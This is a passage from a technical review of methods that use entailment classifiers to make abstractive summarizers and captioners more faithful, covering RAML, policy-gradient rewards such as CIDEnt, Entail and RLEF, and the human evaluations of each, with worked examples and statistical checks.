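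The minimum in the reward creates a different problem when the reference goes beyond the source, as Kang and Hashimoto found for about a third of Gigaword headlines. If a reference adds "thursday" and scores 0.10, a candidate that replaces the word with something harmless and scores 0.95 still gets a reward of only 0.10, no more than the reference it corrects. The reward can therefore favour good paraphrases of a faithful reference, but it can't train the model to leave out what an unfaithful reference adds.

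Random swaps also seldom produce the kind of errors the model makes, which are fluent and plausible. The decoder's vocabulary has 68,885 words, and before the entailment weighting each is equally likely to replace "france". Most replacements turn the headline into nonsense, and "canada" is almost never chosen. As a result, most of the sentences the classifier evaluates are ones the model would not have generated.

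### What the changes did to ROUGE

Li and colleagues trained on the same 3.8 million Gigaword pairs as the North Carolina group. They tested mainly on a set of headlines from *Selective Encoding for Abstractive Sentence Summarization* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2017). The model in that paper filters the source information through a gate between the encoder and decoder, without using entailment.

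| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 43.76 | 22.28 |
| Decoder shared with entailment generation | 44.69 | 22.91 |
| Encoder shared with entailment recognition | 45.11 | 23.87 |
| RAML with entailment reward | 44.71 | 23.74 |
| RAML with ROUGE-2 reward | 43.75 | 23.63 |
| Reinforcement learning with entailment reward | 44.39 | 23.31 |
| Reinforcement learning with ROUGE-2 reward | 43.55 | 22.97 |
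| Shared encoder and entailment RAML | 45.36 | 24.12 |
| Selective encoding | 45.58 | 24.02 |
| Selective encoding, shared encoder and entailment RAML | 46.28 | 24.60 |

The shared encoder adds 1.59 points of ROUGE-2 and entailment RAML adds 1.46, but together they add only 1.84, which suggests that the two methods teach the model some of the same things. Li and colleagues also credit the plain model's score to Zhou and colleagues. If they copied that score instead of training the model themselves, part of each gain may come from other differences in training.

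RAML with a ROUGE-2 reward gains 1.35 points without any entailment classifier, nearly as much as entailment RAML. But only the entailment reward improves ROUGE-1. Li and colleagues report no run with distance alone, which would have shown how much of the gain comes simply from training on damaged references, as in the speech experiments.

Li and colleagues conclude that RAML has a clear advantage over reinforcement learning. With the entailment reward, the difference is 0.43 points of ROUGE-2, based on one implementation of each method. But in *Connecting the Dots Between MLE and RL for Sequence Prediction* (2018), RAML with a ROUGE reward did worse than the other algorithms on a smaller Gigaword set of 200,000 training pairs, so the ranking probably depends on the setup. Li and colleagues also report neither entailment scores nor human judgments for their reinforcement learning models,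 so it is still unclear which method prevents more errors.

### Entailment scores and copied words

Entailment training raised the headlines' average entailment score from 0.46 to 0.63 for the plain model and from 0.57 to 0.71 for the model with selective encoding, almost level with the references' 0.72. By contrast, Guo and colleagues found only a tiny gain on long, mostly copied summaries.

The only classifier Li and colleagues name for scoring headlines is the one they used to weight the training targets. A model trained on a classifier's scores can learn to write headlines that the classifier rates highly, even when those ratings are wrong. Scores from an independent classifier, or a separate score for the model with only the shared encoder, would have been better evidence.

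The entailment-trained model also used fewer novel words (words not in the source), and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is less abstractive in this sense. However, more of the novel words it did use appeared in the reference, so it seems to have dropped mainly the unhelpful ones. Copying more is a legitimate way to make fewer errors, but it is a simpler skill than inference, and other methods can teach it without entailment data.

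Their examples include both corrections and lost content. In one source, Brazilian shares rise because the government has ruled out limits on consumer credit. The plain model's output attributed the rise to "consumer credit concerns", while the new model's output gave the right reason. In another source, a taxi driver in Queens never thought of keeping the diamond rings a passenger had left in his trunk. In the plain model's output, he denied keeping them. The new model's output included only that someone had found diamond rings in a suitcase, which is true but leaves out the driver and his honesty. Li and colleagues suggest combining the entailment reward with ROUGE-2 to prevent such omissions.

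### How many more headlines were correct?

Five postgraduates classified headlines for 500 test sentences as correct or not, where "correct" meant free of wrong information. The proportion of correct headlines was 60.6% for the plain model, 69.4% with selective encoding, and 74.2% with selective encoding and both kinds of entailment training. Selective encoding accounts for 8.8 points of the 13.6-point improvement, and entailment training accounts for the other 4.8 points, or 24 more correct headlines out of 500.

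If we treat the two sets of 500 verdicts as independent samples, the standard error of this difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.694 \times 0.306}{500} + \frac{0.742 \times 0.258}{500}} \approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 10.4 points. If entailment training had no effect, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would still occur about 9% of the time. The effect of selective encoding is much clearer, with an interval from 2.9 to 14.7 points.

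Assuming independence is probably too cautious. The postgraduates seem to have judged all the models on the same 500 sentences, and a sentence that is hard for one model is usually hard for another. A paired test would count only the sentences on which the two models received different verdicts. A net gain of 24 is significant at the 5% level if there were fewer than 150 such sentences, but Li and colleagues do not report the number. We would expect about 203 if the verdicts were unrelated, so they would have to be substantially, but not implausibly, correlated for the gain to be significant.

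Neither calculation accounts for variation between training runs or disagreement among the judges. The judges also did not rate the shared encoder and entailment RAML separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the 4.8 points. Most likely, entailment training prevented some errors, perhaps one in six of those that remained after selective encoding, but 500 headlines are too few to be confident.

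### Recognition as a second task in later models

Later experiments with pretrained models produced mixed results for entailment recognition. In *Analyzing Multi-Task Learning for Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues (2022) gave BART, a pretrained sequence-to-sequence model, an extra round of training on one of six groups of tasks before training it to summarize. Entailment recognition was the worst group overall. On scientific papers, the METEOR score fell from 0.281 without the extra round to between 0.111 and 0.182 with it, depending on how they mixed the tasks. Adding entailment recognition to a group of summarization tasks made little difference.

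Many of Kirstein and colleagues' scores on Reddit posts cluster around either 0.08 or 0.23, which looks more like some runs failing than like a gradual effect of the tasks. The scores also measure similarity to references, not faithfulness. Still, the results don't support the idea that entailment recognition generally prepares a model to summarize. *Exploring Multitask Learning for Low-Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2021) had more success on small datasets with a related task, paraphrase recognition, which consistently improved summaries.

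The closest successor to the shared encoder concerns medical questions. A patient may write a long message about an illness, which a system must reduce to one short question before it can look up an answer. In this field, a long question entails a short one if every answer to the short question also answers the long one, at least in part. Mrini, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Summarization-Entailment Optimization for Consumer Health Question Understanding*, observed that this property also makes the short question a good summary. They could therefore build entailment pairs from summarization data, which avoided the gap between photo captions and news.

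For each patient message, they either kept the correct short question and labeled the pair as entailed, or attached a random short question from another pair and labeled it as not entailed. They trained BART on both tasks at once and simply added the two losses. A follow-up by the same group, Mrini, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2021), in *A Gradually Soft Multi-Task and Data-Augmented Approach to Medical Question Understanding*, weighted them instead:

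$$L = -\lambda \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{rec}}$$

Here $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the loss on recognizing question entailment. The best $\lambda$ for summarization was between 0.5 and 0.8. The follow-up still shared the whole encoder but gave each task its own decoder. A penalty kept the decoders' lower layers close to each other and became weaker towards the top.

Both papers asked two annotators which of two short questions was more factually correct given the patient's message. The last two columns give the advantage of joint training over BART trained only to summarize.

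| Collection | ROUGE-1, summarization only | ROUGE-1, added losses | ROUGE-1, weighted losses | Correctness, added losses | Correctness, weighted losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeQSum | 45.7 | 48.5 | 49.2 | −1.25% | 0% |
| HealthCareMagic | 44.5 | 42.1 | 45.9 | +2.50% | +1.25% |
| iCliniq | 48.7 | 53.5 | 54.2 | 0% | +5.00% |

ROUGE improved in five of six cases, but correctness hardly changed. Two annotators who each judged 40 pairs per collection would cast 80 votes, so 1.25% is a single vote. By that count, adding the losses produced a net gain of one vote out of 240, and weighting them produced a net gain of five. The annotators found larger gains in how much of the patient's concern the question captured, up to 12.5% with weighted losses. In the follow-up's main example, a patient wants a specialist in South Carolina. The baseline's question covers only where to find a specialist,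 which is incomplete but not wrong, and the jointly trained model's question includes the state.

The negative examples used by Mrini and colleagues could explain this pattern. They were random questions from other patients, which usually concern a different illness, so a classifier can reject them by comparing topics. It never has to notice a wrong dose or a wrong state in a question that is otherwise right. This training can teach a model to identify what a message is about, but not to avoid small factual errors.

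A recent system takes its negative examples from language models' own errors. In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) had four language models answer questions from supplied passages, half of which lacked the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked each token the passage did not support. The researchers then attached a small classifier to a middle layer of the answering model and trained it to predict these marks, adding its loss to the usual one with equal weight. Training the classifier also updates the layers beneath it, much as in the shared encoder.

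For Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, the share of answers with unsupported content fell from 57.0% to 13.3%. Fine-tuning on reference answers without the classifier reduced it only to 43.8%. Some of the improvement came from declining to answer, since the model's refusal rate rose from 23% to 45%, close to the ideal of 50%. But errors also fell from 43.0% to 15.5% on the questions that the passages did answer, so refusals don't explain all of the improvement. The newer Qwen3-4B produced far fewer unsupported answers to begin with, and its share fell from 5.6% to 3.6%.

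These reductions are far larger than any in the medical experiments, which fits the view that a recognition task helps most when its examples resemble the generator's real mistakes. However, the reductions are based on automatic labels. Ridder and colleagues had one person check 100 of the labeled responses, and the labels agreed well with that person's judgment (an F1 score of 95.4%), but no human readers compared the models' answers before and after training.

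## Rewarding outputs that the reference entails

Training can also use an entailment classifier to score the generator's outputs and make high-scoring ones more probable. *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards* (Pasunuru and Bansal, 2017) did this for video captions, and *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (Pasunuru and Bansal, 2018) did it for news summaries. In both papers the classifier's premise is a human-written reference, so the reward measures whether the output follows from the reference, not whether it follows from the source.

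### Getting a gradient from a score

The classifier's score has no slope for gradient descent to follow, because the decoder picks whole words. Suppose the decoder gives "canada" a probability of 0.50 as the first word of the fencing headline, "france" 0.40 and "china" 0.10. Raising "france" to 0.41 changes neither the headline nor the score. When "france" overtakes "canada", the headline changes and the score jumps.

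A policy gradient method uses the expected reward instead, which does change smoothly. If $r(y)$ is the reward for output $y$, the expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$. Since $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$, the gradient is

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

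There are too many possible outputs to sum over, so the training program samples one output $y^s$ and uses $r(y^s)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y^s \mid x)$ to estimate the gradient. This method, called REINFORCE, amounts to cross-entropy training on the model's own output, weighted by the reward, and the classifier only has to output a number.

One sample gives a noisy estimate. An entailment probability is never negative, so REINFORCE makes even a Canadian headline that scores 0.05 slightly more probable whenever the model samples it. Over many samples the better headlines gain more and win, but training may not see enough of them. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled output:

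$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,b\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big] = b \sum_y \nabla p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, chose the reward of the greedy output $\hat{y}$, which the model writes when it picks the most probable word at every step. The estimate becomes

$$\nabla J \approx \big(r(y^s) - r(\hat{y})\big)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y^s \mid x)$$

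Training makes a sample more probable if it scores higher than the greedy output and less probable if it scores lower. Earlier methods had to train an extra component to predict a suitable baseline, but this method uses the greedy output as the baseline, so it only has to generate one more output.

### One update with numbers

Suppose the greedy headline begins with "canada" and scores 0.05, while the sampled headline begins with "france" and scores 0.90. The difference is 0.85. The decoder computes a raw score, or logit, for each word before it converts these scores into probabilities. For the first word, the gradient with respect to each logit is 0.85 × (1 − probability) for "france", which the model sampled, and 0.85 × (0 − probability) for the other words. With a step size of 1, applied directly to the logits, the update looks like this:

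| First word | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| canada | 0.500 | −0.425 | 0.301 |
| france | 0.400 | +0.510 | 0.614 |
| china | 0.100 | −0.085 | 0.085 |

Real training takes far smaller steps and changes the parameters that produce the logits. After this update, "france" is the greedy choice and the baseline rises to 0.90. If the next sample begins with "canada" and scores 0.05, its score minus the baseline is −0.85, and the same calculation lowers the probability of "canada" from 0.30 to 0.13. RAML has no such direct way to lower that probability.

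If the sample is identical to the greedy headline, the difference is zero and the model learns nothing from it. The factor of 0.85 applies to every word of the sample, so if the French headline had ended with an invented "in paris" and still scored above the greedy one, training would have made "paris" more probable too.

*A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) replaced the greedy output with other samples as the baseline. The model writes five captions for each image, and the baseline for each caption is the average reward of the other four. The gradients varied less, and the score on the caption metric CIDEr rose from 126.6 to 129.6 for a Transformer. For another model, the average score over five training runs rose only from 127.3 to 127.9. Comparing outputs with other samples has since become common for large language models. GRPO, the method used for DeepSeek-R1,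 also does this, as Nel (2026) notes in *GRADE*.

### Passing gradients through soft words

Another solution is to give the classifier a mixture of words. A classifier first converts each word into a vector, so the generator can supply an average of these vectors, weighted by its own probabilities:

$$\bar{e}_t = \sum_{i} p_\theta(i \mid y_{<t}, x)\, e_i$$

In the example, the first vector would be half "canada", four tenths "france" and one tenth "china". It changes smoothly with the probabilities, so ordinary gradients can pass from the classifier back to the generator. But no real word has this vector, and the classifier has never been trained on mixtures. The generator and the classifier must also share a vocabulary.

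*BERTTune* (Jauregi Unanue, Parnell and Piccardi, 2021) used soft words to fine-tune translation models on BERTScore, which compares an output with its reference using word vectors. The best variant raised BLEU by 0.11 to 0.58 points on four language pairs. On German-to-English validation data, BERTScore peaked in the second pass through the training data and had fallen back to its starting level by the fourth.

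That variant, called Gumbel-softmax, adds random noise to the probabilities and sharpens them until one word dominates. *Explaining Question Answering Models through Text Generation* (2020) combines it with a "straight-through" step, in which the classifier receives a real word but the gradient calculation treats it as a mixture. This removes the mismatch between training and use, but the gradient is only approximate. Nel trained a language model this way to continue film reviews positively. The average reward on test prompts was 0.763, against 0.617 for REINFORCE and 0.510 for PPO, a more elaborate policy gradient method. None of these three papers used an entailment classifier or measured faithfulness, so it is an open question whether soft words would improve faithfulness.

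### Correcting a caption reward

CIDEr scores the phrases that a caption shares with several human-written captions, and gives less weight to common phrases. Like ROUGE, it barely penalizes a single wrong word. During training, one of Pasunuru and Bansal's models wrote "a man and a whale are swimming in a pool" for a video of a man and a woman. The caption scored 192.5 on CIDEr, but its entailment probability was only 0.02. They therefore defined a corrected reward:

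$$\text{CIDEnt}(y) = \begin{cases} \text{CIDEr}(y) - \lambda & \text{if } \text{Ent}(y) < \beta \\ \text{CIDEr}(y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A text classifier can't take a video as its premise, so it tests $y$ against each reference caption, and $\text{Ent}(y)$ is the highest entailment probability. MSR-VTT has 20 references per video and YouTube2Text has about 40, so a correct caption is fairly likely to follow from at least one. The captions also resemble the classifier's training data, SNLI, which consists of captions. The threshold $\beta$ is 0.33, and the penalty $\lambda$ is roughly the average CIDEr score before reward training (0.45 for MSR-VTT and 0.75 for YouTube2Text). The whale caption has a CIDEr score of 1.925, so its reward would still be above average after the larger penalty.

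| Training on MSR-VTT | CIDEr | CIDEnt |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 44.6 | 34.4 |
| CIDEr reward | 51.0 | 37.4 |
| CIDEnt reward | 51.7 | 44.0 |

The gap between the two columns shows how many captions fail the entailment check. If the test used the same penalty of 45 points on this scale, about 23% failed after cross-entropy training, 30% after training on CIDEr and 17% after training on CIDEnt. On YouTube2Text the same calculation gives 21%, 27% and 23%. Training on CIDEr, which rewards only phrase overlap, apparently made unsupported captions more common, and adding the entailment correction reversed most or all of that increase.

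People also judged 250 MSR-VTT captions for how well they fit the video. They preferred the CIDEnt model in 18.4% of cases (46) and the CIDEr model in 11.6% (29), and saw no difference in the other 70%. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time, according to a two-sided sign test. The CIDEnt model also led on YouTube2Text, by 13.6% to 8.4%.

The entailment penalty's effect depended on the reward it was added to. When Pasunuru and Bansal used BLEU as the reward, BLEU rose, but people rated the captions below those of the cross-entropy model. Adding the entailment penalty to BLEU did not fix this.

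### The Entail reward for summaries

For news, Pasunuru and Bansal made entailment a reward of its own. They started from a pointer-generator trained on CNN/DailyMail, and trained a classifier on SNLI and MultiNLI. For a summary $y$ with $n$ sentences and a reference $y^*$, the reward is

$$r_{\text{Entail}}(y) = \frac{|y|}{|y^*|} \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e(y^*, y_j)$$

where $e(y^*, y_j)$ is the probability that the whole reference entails sentence $y_j$, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$. They used the greedy output as the baseline.

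They combined this reward with cross-entropy in a mixed loss, to keep the summaries readable:

$$L = \gamma\, L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma)\, L_{\text{CE}}$$

For the Entail reward, $\gamma$ is 0.9999. Both losses produce gradients of the form "weight times $\nabla \log p$". If a sampled summary's reward is 0.05 higher than the greedy summary's, its weight is about 500 times that of the reference, assuming the code adds up both losses over the tokens in the same way. Cross-entropy at this strength can hardly have restrained the model. The short training probably restrained it more, since Pasunuru and Bansal used only 5,000 of the 287,226 training articles and a very low learning rate.

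To train on two rewards, they alternated between them from batch to batch, so they did not have to tune the weights of a combined reward. However, alternating comes close to training on the unweighted sum of the two rewards. Each update is proportional to the difference between the sample's reward and the greedy output's, so a reward whose values vary more has more influence.

### When transitivity fails

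With news, unlike video, a classifier could take the source as its premise. Pasunuru and Bansal chose the reference because it is shorter, and argued by transitivity that if the source entails the reference and the reference entails the summary, then the source entails the summary. They report that using the full article worked less well, most likely because their classifier had not been trained on such long premises. They give no figures and do not name the measure. If they used ROUGE or METEOR, the comparison favoured the reference, since both metrics reward similarity to it.

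An output that follows from the reference is guaranteed to follow from the source only if the source entails the reference, and often it does not. Fabbri and colleagues found that many CNN/DailyMail references contain links and teasers for other articles. One, about the footballer Radamel Falcao, ends "click here for the latest manchester united news". The reference would entail a summary that copied this line, even if the article did not.

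Transitivity can fail even when the reference is faithful, because entailment here means that a reader would find the hypothesis most likely true. Suppose an article reports that a council approved a bridge on Monday and that a judge stopped the project on Friday. The reference is "Council approves new bridge", and the summary is "The city will get a new bridge". The article supports the reference, and someone who read only the reference would probably accept the summary. But the article contradicts the summary, because it reports the judge's decision, which the reference omits.

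The reward also fails to credit correct statements that the reference omits. The fencing source mentions the world championships, but the reference headline does not. Both "france wins gold at world championships" and the invented "france wins gold in paris" are therefore neutral with respect to the reference. A classifier given only the reference cannot distinguish supported details from invented ones. A generator trained on its scores learns to include the same facts as the reference, which is useful for summarization but is not the same as staying faithful to the source.

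The pointer-generator's sentences had an average entailment probability of 0.27 with the reference as the premise. When Guo and colleagues scored a similar model's summaries with the article as the premise, the average was 0.907. The two classifiers differ, so the comparison is rough, but most of what these models write evidently has support in the article and not in the reference.

### What the length factor rewards

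Pasunuru and Bansal added the factor $|y|/|y^*|$ because very short sentences got misleadingly high entailment scores. But it also changes how the reward treats unsupported sentences. If all sentences have the same length $\ell$, then $|y| = n\ell$ and the reward simplifies to

$$r_{\text{Entail}}(y) = \frac{\ell}{|y^*|}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e(y^*, y_j)$$

The length factor turns the average into a sum, so every extra sentence with a score above zero increases the reward. For example, if the reference has 60 tokens and the summary has two 20-token sentences that each score 0.50, the reward is 0.50 × 40/60, or 0.33. Adding a third 20-token sentence that scores only 0.05 lowers the average to 0.35 but raises the length factor to 1, so the reward rises to 0.35. The generator is therefore rewarded for adding a sentence that the classifier almost certainly rejects. Repeating an entailed sentence would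 increase the reward even more, though the pointer-generator has a separate mechanism against repetition. The length factor also keeps growing when the summary is longer than the reference.

### Did the Entail reward work?

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | METEOR | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 39.41 | 17.33 | 18.27 | 27.21 |
| ROUGE reward | 39.99 | 17.72 | 18.93 | 28.23 |
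| Entail reward | 39.53 | 17.51 | 20.15 | 28.98 |
| ROUGE and Entail | 40.37 | 17.89 | 19.94 | not reported |
| Weighted ROUGE | 40.36 | 17.97 | 19.84 | not reported |
| Weighted ROUGE and Entail | 40.43 | 18.00 | 20.02 | not reported |

A second new reward, "Weighted ROUGE", counts a word more heavily if a separate model rates it as important. The entailment score is the average probability, in percent, that the reference entails a summary sentence. It rose by 1.77 points with the Entail reward, but a plain ROUGE reward raised it by 1.02 points without any entailment classifier. The 0.75-point difference is statistically significant but small. It was also measured with the same kind of classifier that supplied the reward, which was right on 74.5% of MultiNLI's validation pairs. Pasunuru and Bansal report similar trends with the article as the premise but don't give the numbers.

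METEOR rose much more than ROUGE, from 18.27 to 20.15. The length factor encourages longer summaries, which tend to score higher on METEOR because it gives recall far more weight than precision. This may explain the larger rise, but Pasunuru and Bansal do not report how long the summaries were. More copying does not explain the gains, since 2.63% of pairs of neighbouring words in the Entail model's summaries were absent from the article, compared with 2.23% for cross-entropy.

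Crowdworkers compared 100 summaries from the model trained with the weighted ROUGE and Entail rewards against those of the original pointer-generator. They preferred the new model on relevance 55 times and the old one 34 times, with 11 ties. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 3% of the time. But relevance again covered more than correctness, so the preference could come entirely from the weighted ROUGE reward. Crowdworkers may also be poor judges of such differences. When Fabbri and colleagues had crowdworkers and experts rate the same summaries, the two groups' scores were essentially uncorrelated.

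### The missing count of errors

This paper and the one by Guo and colleagues both report automatic entailment scores, and crowdworkers in both studies were told to consider correctness as one part of relevance. Guo and colleagues also report an automatic count of unsupported names. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) object that neither paper evaluates whether entailment training makes summaries more correct, which is too harsh as worded.

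But Falke and colleagues argue that only manual inspection can establish correctness reliably, and neither paper had people count errors. The objection is right on this point, because an entailment score shares the classifier's mistakes and so cannot replace a human count. A count was also feasible. Li and colleagues had people check 500 headlines in 2018, and Falke and colleagues paid nine crowdworkers 20 cents each per summary, or $180 for 100 summaries. But a convincing comparison would have needed several hundred summaries, since Falke and colleagues found errors in only 8% of those from the pointer-generator.

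The expert ratings by Fabbri and colleagues come closest to the missing evaluation. Their experts gave one model from the 2018 paper 4.82 out of 5 for consistency, compared with 4.65 for the pointer-generator. Fabbri and colleagues list the model under the name of the weighted ROUGE reward and do not specify whether it was also trained on the Entail reward.

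## Rewarding outputs that the source itself entails

A reward based on the source needs a classifier that can handle premises as long as a news article, and Pasunuru and Bansal's apparently could not. Pang, Lelkes and colleagues (2021) therefore collected entailment labels for whole articles in *AgreeSum*. In 2023, Roit and colleagues used a much larger classifier as the only reward and had people check the resulting summaries against their articles.

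### Entailment labels for whole articles

In the AgreeSum task, a model reads roughly four articles on the same event and writes a summary that every article should entail. The human-written summaries come from Wikipedia's portal for current events. For 1,025 of these, annotators read up to eight related articles and decided whether each contained all the information in the summary. Five people judged each of the 7,750 article-summary pairs, and the majority answer counted. The article entailed the summary in only about half of the pairs.

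A classifier trained on MultiNLI failed on these pairs, mostly because it rejected too many. T5-large, a pretrained sequence-to-sequence model from Google, did much better and was right on 81.3% of pairs after training on the new labels. Pang and colleagues also report 79.1% for "vanilla" T5-large, apparently the same model without that training, so the pretrained model may have mattered more than the labels. For the reward they used a small T5, which was right on 79.5%.

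The reward for a sampled summary $y$ adds up one verdict per article:

$$Q(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} F(x_k, y)$$

Here $F$ is 1 if the classifier finds that article $x_k$ entails the summary, and −1 if not. The reward is 2 if three of the four articles entail the summary, 0 if two do, and −4 if none do. Since the reward can be negative, the policy gradient makes poorly supported summaries less probable even without a baseline.

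Training alternated between this reward and cross-entropy on the human-written summaries. Pang and colleagues also added a discriminator, a small network that learns to distinguish the model's summaries from human-written ones, and trained the summarizer to make that distinction harder. Without the discriminator, the summaries became meaningless even though the cross-entropy updates continued. An entailment classifier's output is unreliable when the hypothesis is not well formed.

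Human raters then judged the summaries for all 150 test clusters. The last column gives the share of three-word sequences that also appear in the articles.

| Method | An article entails the summary (%) | All articles entail it (%) | Copied sequences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on single articles | 54.0 | 20.1 | 60.4 |
| Fine-tuning on single articles, then clusters | 50.7 | 23.3 | 26.1 |
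| The same, choosing the best of eight candidates | 59.3 | 33.6 | 26.7 |
| Entailment reward | 66.0 | 39.1 | 47.3 |
| Best opening sentence from the articles | 65.1 | 27.3 | 100.0 |

The second row is the fairest baseline, because the rewarded model had much the same supervised training. The reward raised full agreement by 15.8 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 26. It also nearly doubled copying.

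In the third row, an entailment classifier picks one of eight candidate summaries, and the model gets no further training. This closes about two thirds of the gap to the rewarded model, and with 150 clusters the remaining 5.5 points could easily be chance. When Pang and colleagues applied the same selection to the rewarded model, the classifier could no longer identify better summaries. Its figure for full agreement rose from 30.7% to 40.0%, but the raters' figure fell from 39.1% to 37.0%.

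*Multi-Perspective Abstractive Answer Summarization* (2021), which covers summaries of several people's answers to a question, keeps the premises short by comparing the summary with one input sentence at a time. The reward is the highest entailment score among these comparisons. This suits a classifier trained on sentences, but a summary that combines facts from two answers can score low because no single sentence entails it.

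### Entailment as the main reward

Roit and colleagues call their method RLEF, short for reinforcement learning with entailment feedback. They first trained T5 on XSum with cross-entropy until ROUGE stopped improving. They then kept a frozen copy of this model, the anchor, and continued training the original with a policy gradient, using no references or discriminator.

The classifier is an 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on ANLI, whose premises are short passages. It reads the article and the complete summary and outputs the character "1" for entailment or "0" for anything else, so neutral and contradictory summaries are treated alike. If $e(x,y)$ is the probability of "1", the reward for token $y_n$ is

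$$r_{\text{NLI}}(y_n) = \begin{cases} \log e(x,y) & \text{if } y_n \text{ is the end-of-summary token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The entailment reward arrives only at the last token because the classifier cannot judge half a sentence. Every token also receives a KL term, which compares the anchor's probability $p_0$ with the current model's:

$$r_{\text{KL}}(y_n) = \log \frac{p_0(y_n \mid y_{<n}, x)}{p_\theta(y_n \mid y_{<n}, x)}$$

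This is negative when the current model likes a token more than the anchor did. A weight $\alpha$ combines the two:

$$r(y_n) = (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{NLI}}(y_n) + \alpha\, r_{\text{KL}}(y_n)$$

Over a whole summary, the rewards add up to

$$R(y) = (1-\alpha) \log e(x,y) + \alpha \log \frac{p_0(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

A second network, which starts from the same supervised model, learns to predict the remaining reward at each token, and this prediction serves as the baseline. Only this network trained for the first 5,000 of 20,000 steps, because a poor baseline could have damaged a summarizer that already worked.

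### A worked reward for two summaries

Suppose the anchor assigns the higher probability to the Canadian headline from the fencing example, and training has begun to correct this. All probabilities below are invented.

| | "canada wins ..." | "france wins ..." |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment probability $e$ | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| $\log e$ | −3.00 | −0.11 |
| Probability under the anchor | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Probability under the current model | 0.05 | 0.10 |
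| Log ratio, anchor to current model | +0.69 | −1.61 |
| Total reward, $\alpha = 0.1$ | −2.63 | −0.26 |
| Total reward, $\alpha = 0.2$ | −2.26 | −0.41 |

For the French headline at $\alpha = 0.1$, the total is 0.9 × (−0.11) + 0.1 × (−1.61), or −0.26. The KL term already lowers this total more than the classifier's remaining uncertainty does, but the total is still much higher than the Canadian headline's, so training continues to favour the French one.

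If training could run to its ideal end point, the model's distribution would be

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\; e(x,y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

The exponent is 9 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 4 at $\alpha = 0.2$. With an exponent of 9, the French headline gains on the Canadian one by a factor of 18⁹, about 200 billion. The corresponding factor in Li and colleagues' RAML targets is at most 3.2.

Such a steep reward also magnifies small differences. If a detailed summary has an entailment probability of 0.80 and a vague one has 0.99, the vague summary gains by a factor of 6.8 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 2.3 at $\alpha = 0.2$. The classifier will usually give a detailed summary a slightly lower probability, even an entirely correct one, because more of its content could be wrong.

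### Results on XSum

Roit and colleagues compared two versions of RLEF with three supervised models, two of which used the same classifier in a simpler way. One of these two trained only on the 60% of references that the classifier accepted. The other trained on all references, with a phrase before each article marking whether its reference was entailed, and received the "entailed" phrase at test time. All models in the table have 11 billion parameters. Q2 is an automatic metric that generates questions from the summary and checks whether the article gives the same answers.

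| Training | Entailed, by classifier (%) | Q2 | ROUGE-1 | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 21.7 |
| Supervised, filtered references | 74.5 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 20.7 |
| Supervised, marked references | 71.6 | 43.3 | 45.2 | 20.9 |
| RLEF, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 83.2 | 48.4 | 44.8 | 20.1 |
| RLEF, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 94.7 | 54.8 | 41.8 | 17.7 |

The increase in Q2 is better evidence than the classifier's own score, because Q2 was not part of the reward. ROUGE-1 fell by 3.5 points with the lighter penalty, as expected on a dataset whose references are mostly unfaithful. The two RLEF versions also differ in sampling temperature (0.3 for $\alpha = 0.2$ and 1 for $\alpha = 0.1$). In further runs, a higher temperature and a lower $\alpha$ each raised the entailment score.

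This reward led to little copying, unlike the one in AgreeSum. The share of summary words that also occur in the article rose from 68.9% to 75.0%, but the copied stretches stayed very short.

Three people then rated each model's summaries for 100 test articles. They answered four yes-or-no questions and were told to answer "no" for any slight deviation. A summary was attributable if one could truthfully put "according to the news article" in front of it. The other columns show whether it captured the main idea and whether it was free of unimportant detail. The fourth question was about comprehensibility, and nearly all summaries passed.

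| Summaries | Attributable (%) | Main idea (%) | Concise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written references | 23.6 ± 4.8 | 62.6 ± 5.4 | 30.3 ± 5.2 |
| Supervised | 27.3 ± 5.0 | 61.6 ± 5.5 | 35.0 ± 5.4 |
| Supervised, filtered references | 31.3 ± 5.2 | 61.3 ± 5.5 | 34.3 ± 5.3 |
| RLEF, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 39.0 ± 5.5 | 70.6 ± 5.1 | 45.3 ± 5.6 |
| RLEF, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 56.6 ± 5.6 | 78.0 ± 4.7 | 61.0 ± 5.5 |

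Attribution doubled, by far the largest improvement in human judgments of faithfulness among the news experiments discussed so far. Filtering the references with the same classifier gained only 4 points, which is within the margin of error, so using the classifier to judge the model's own summaries made a great difference.

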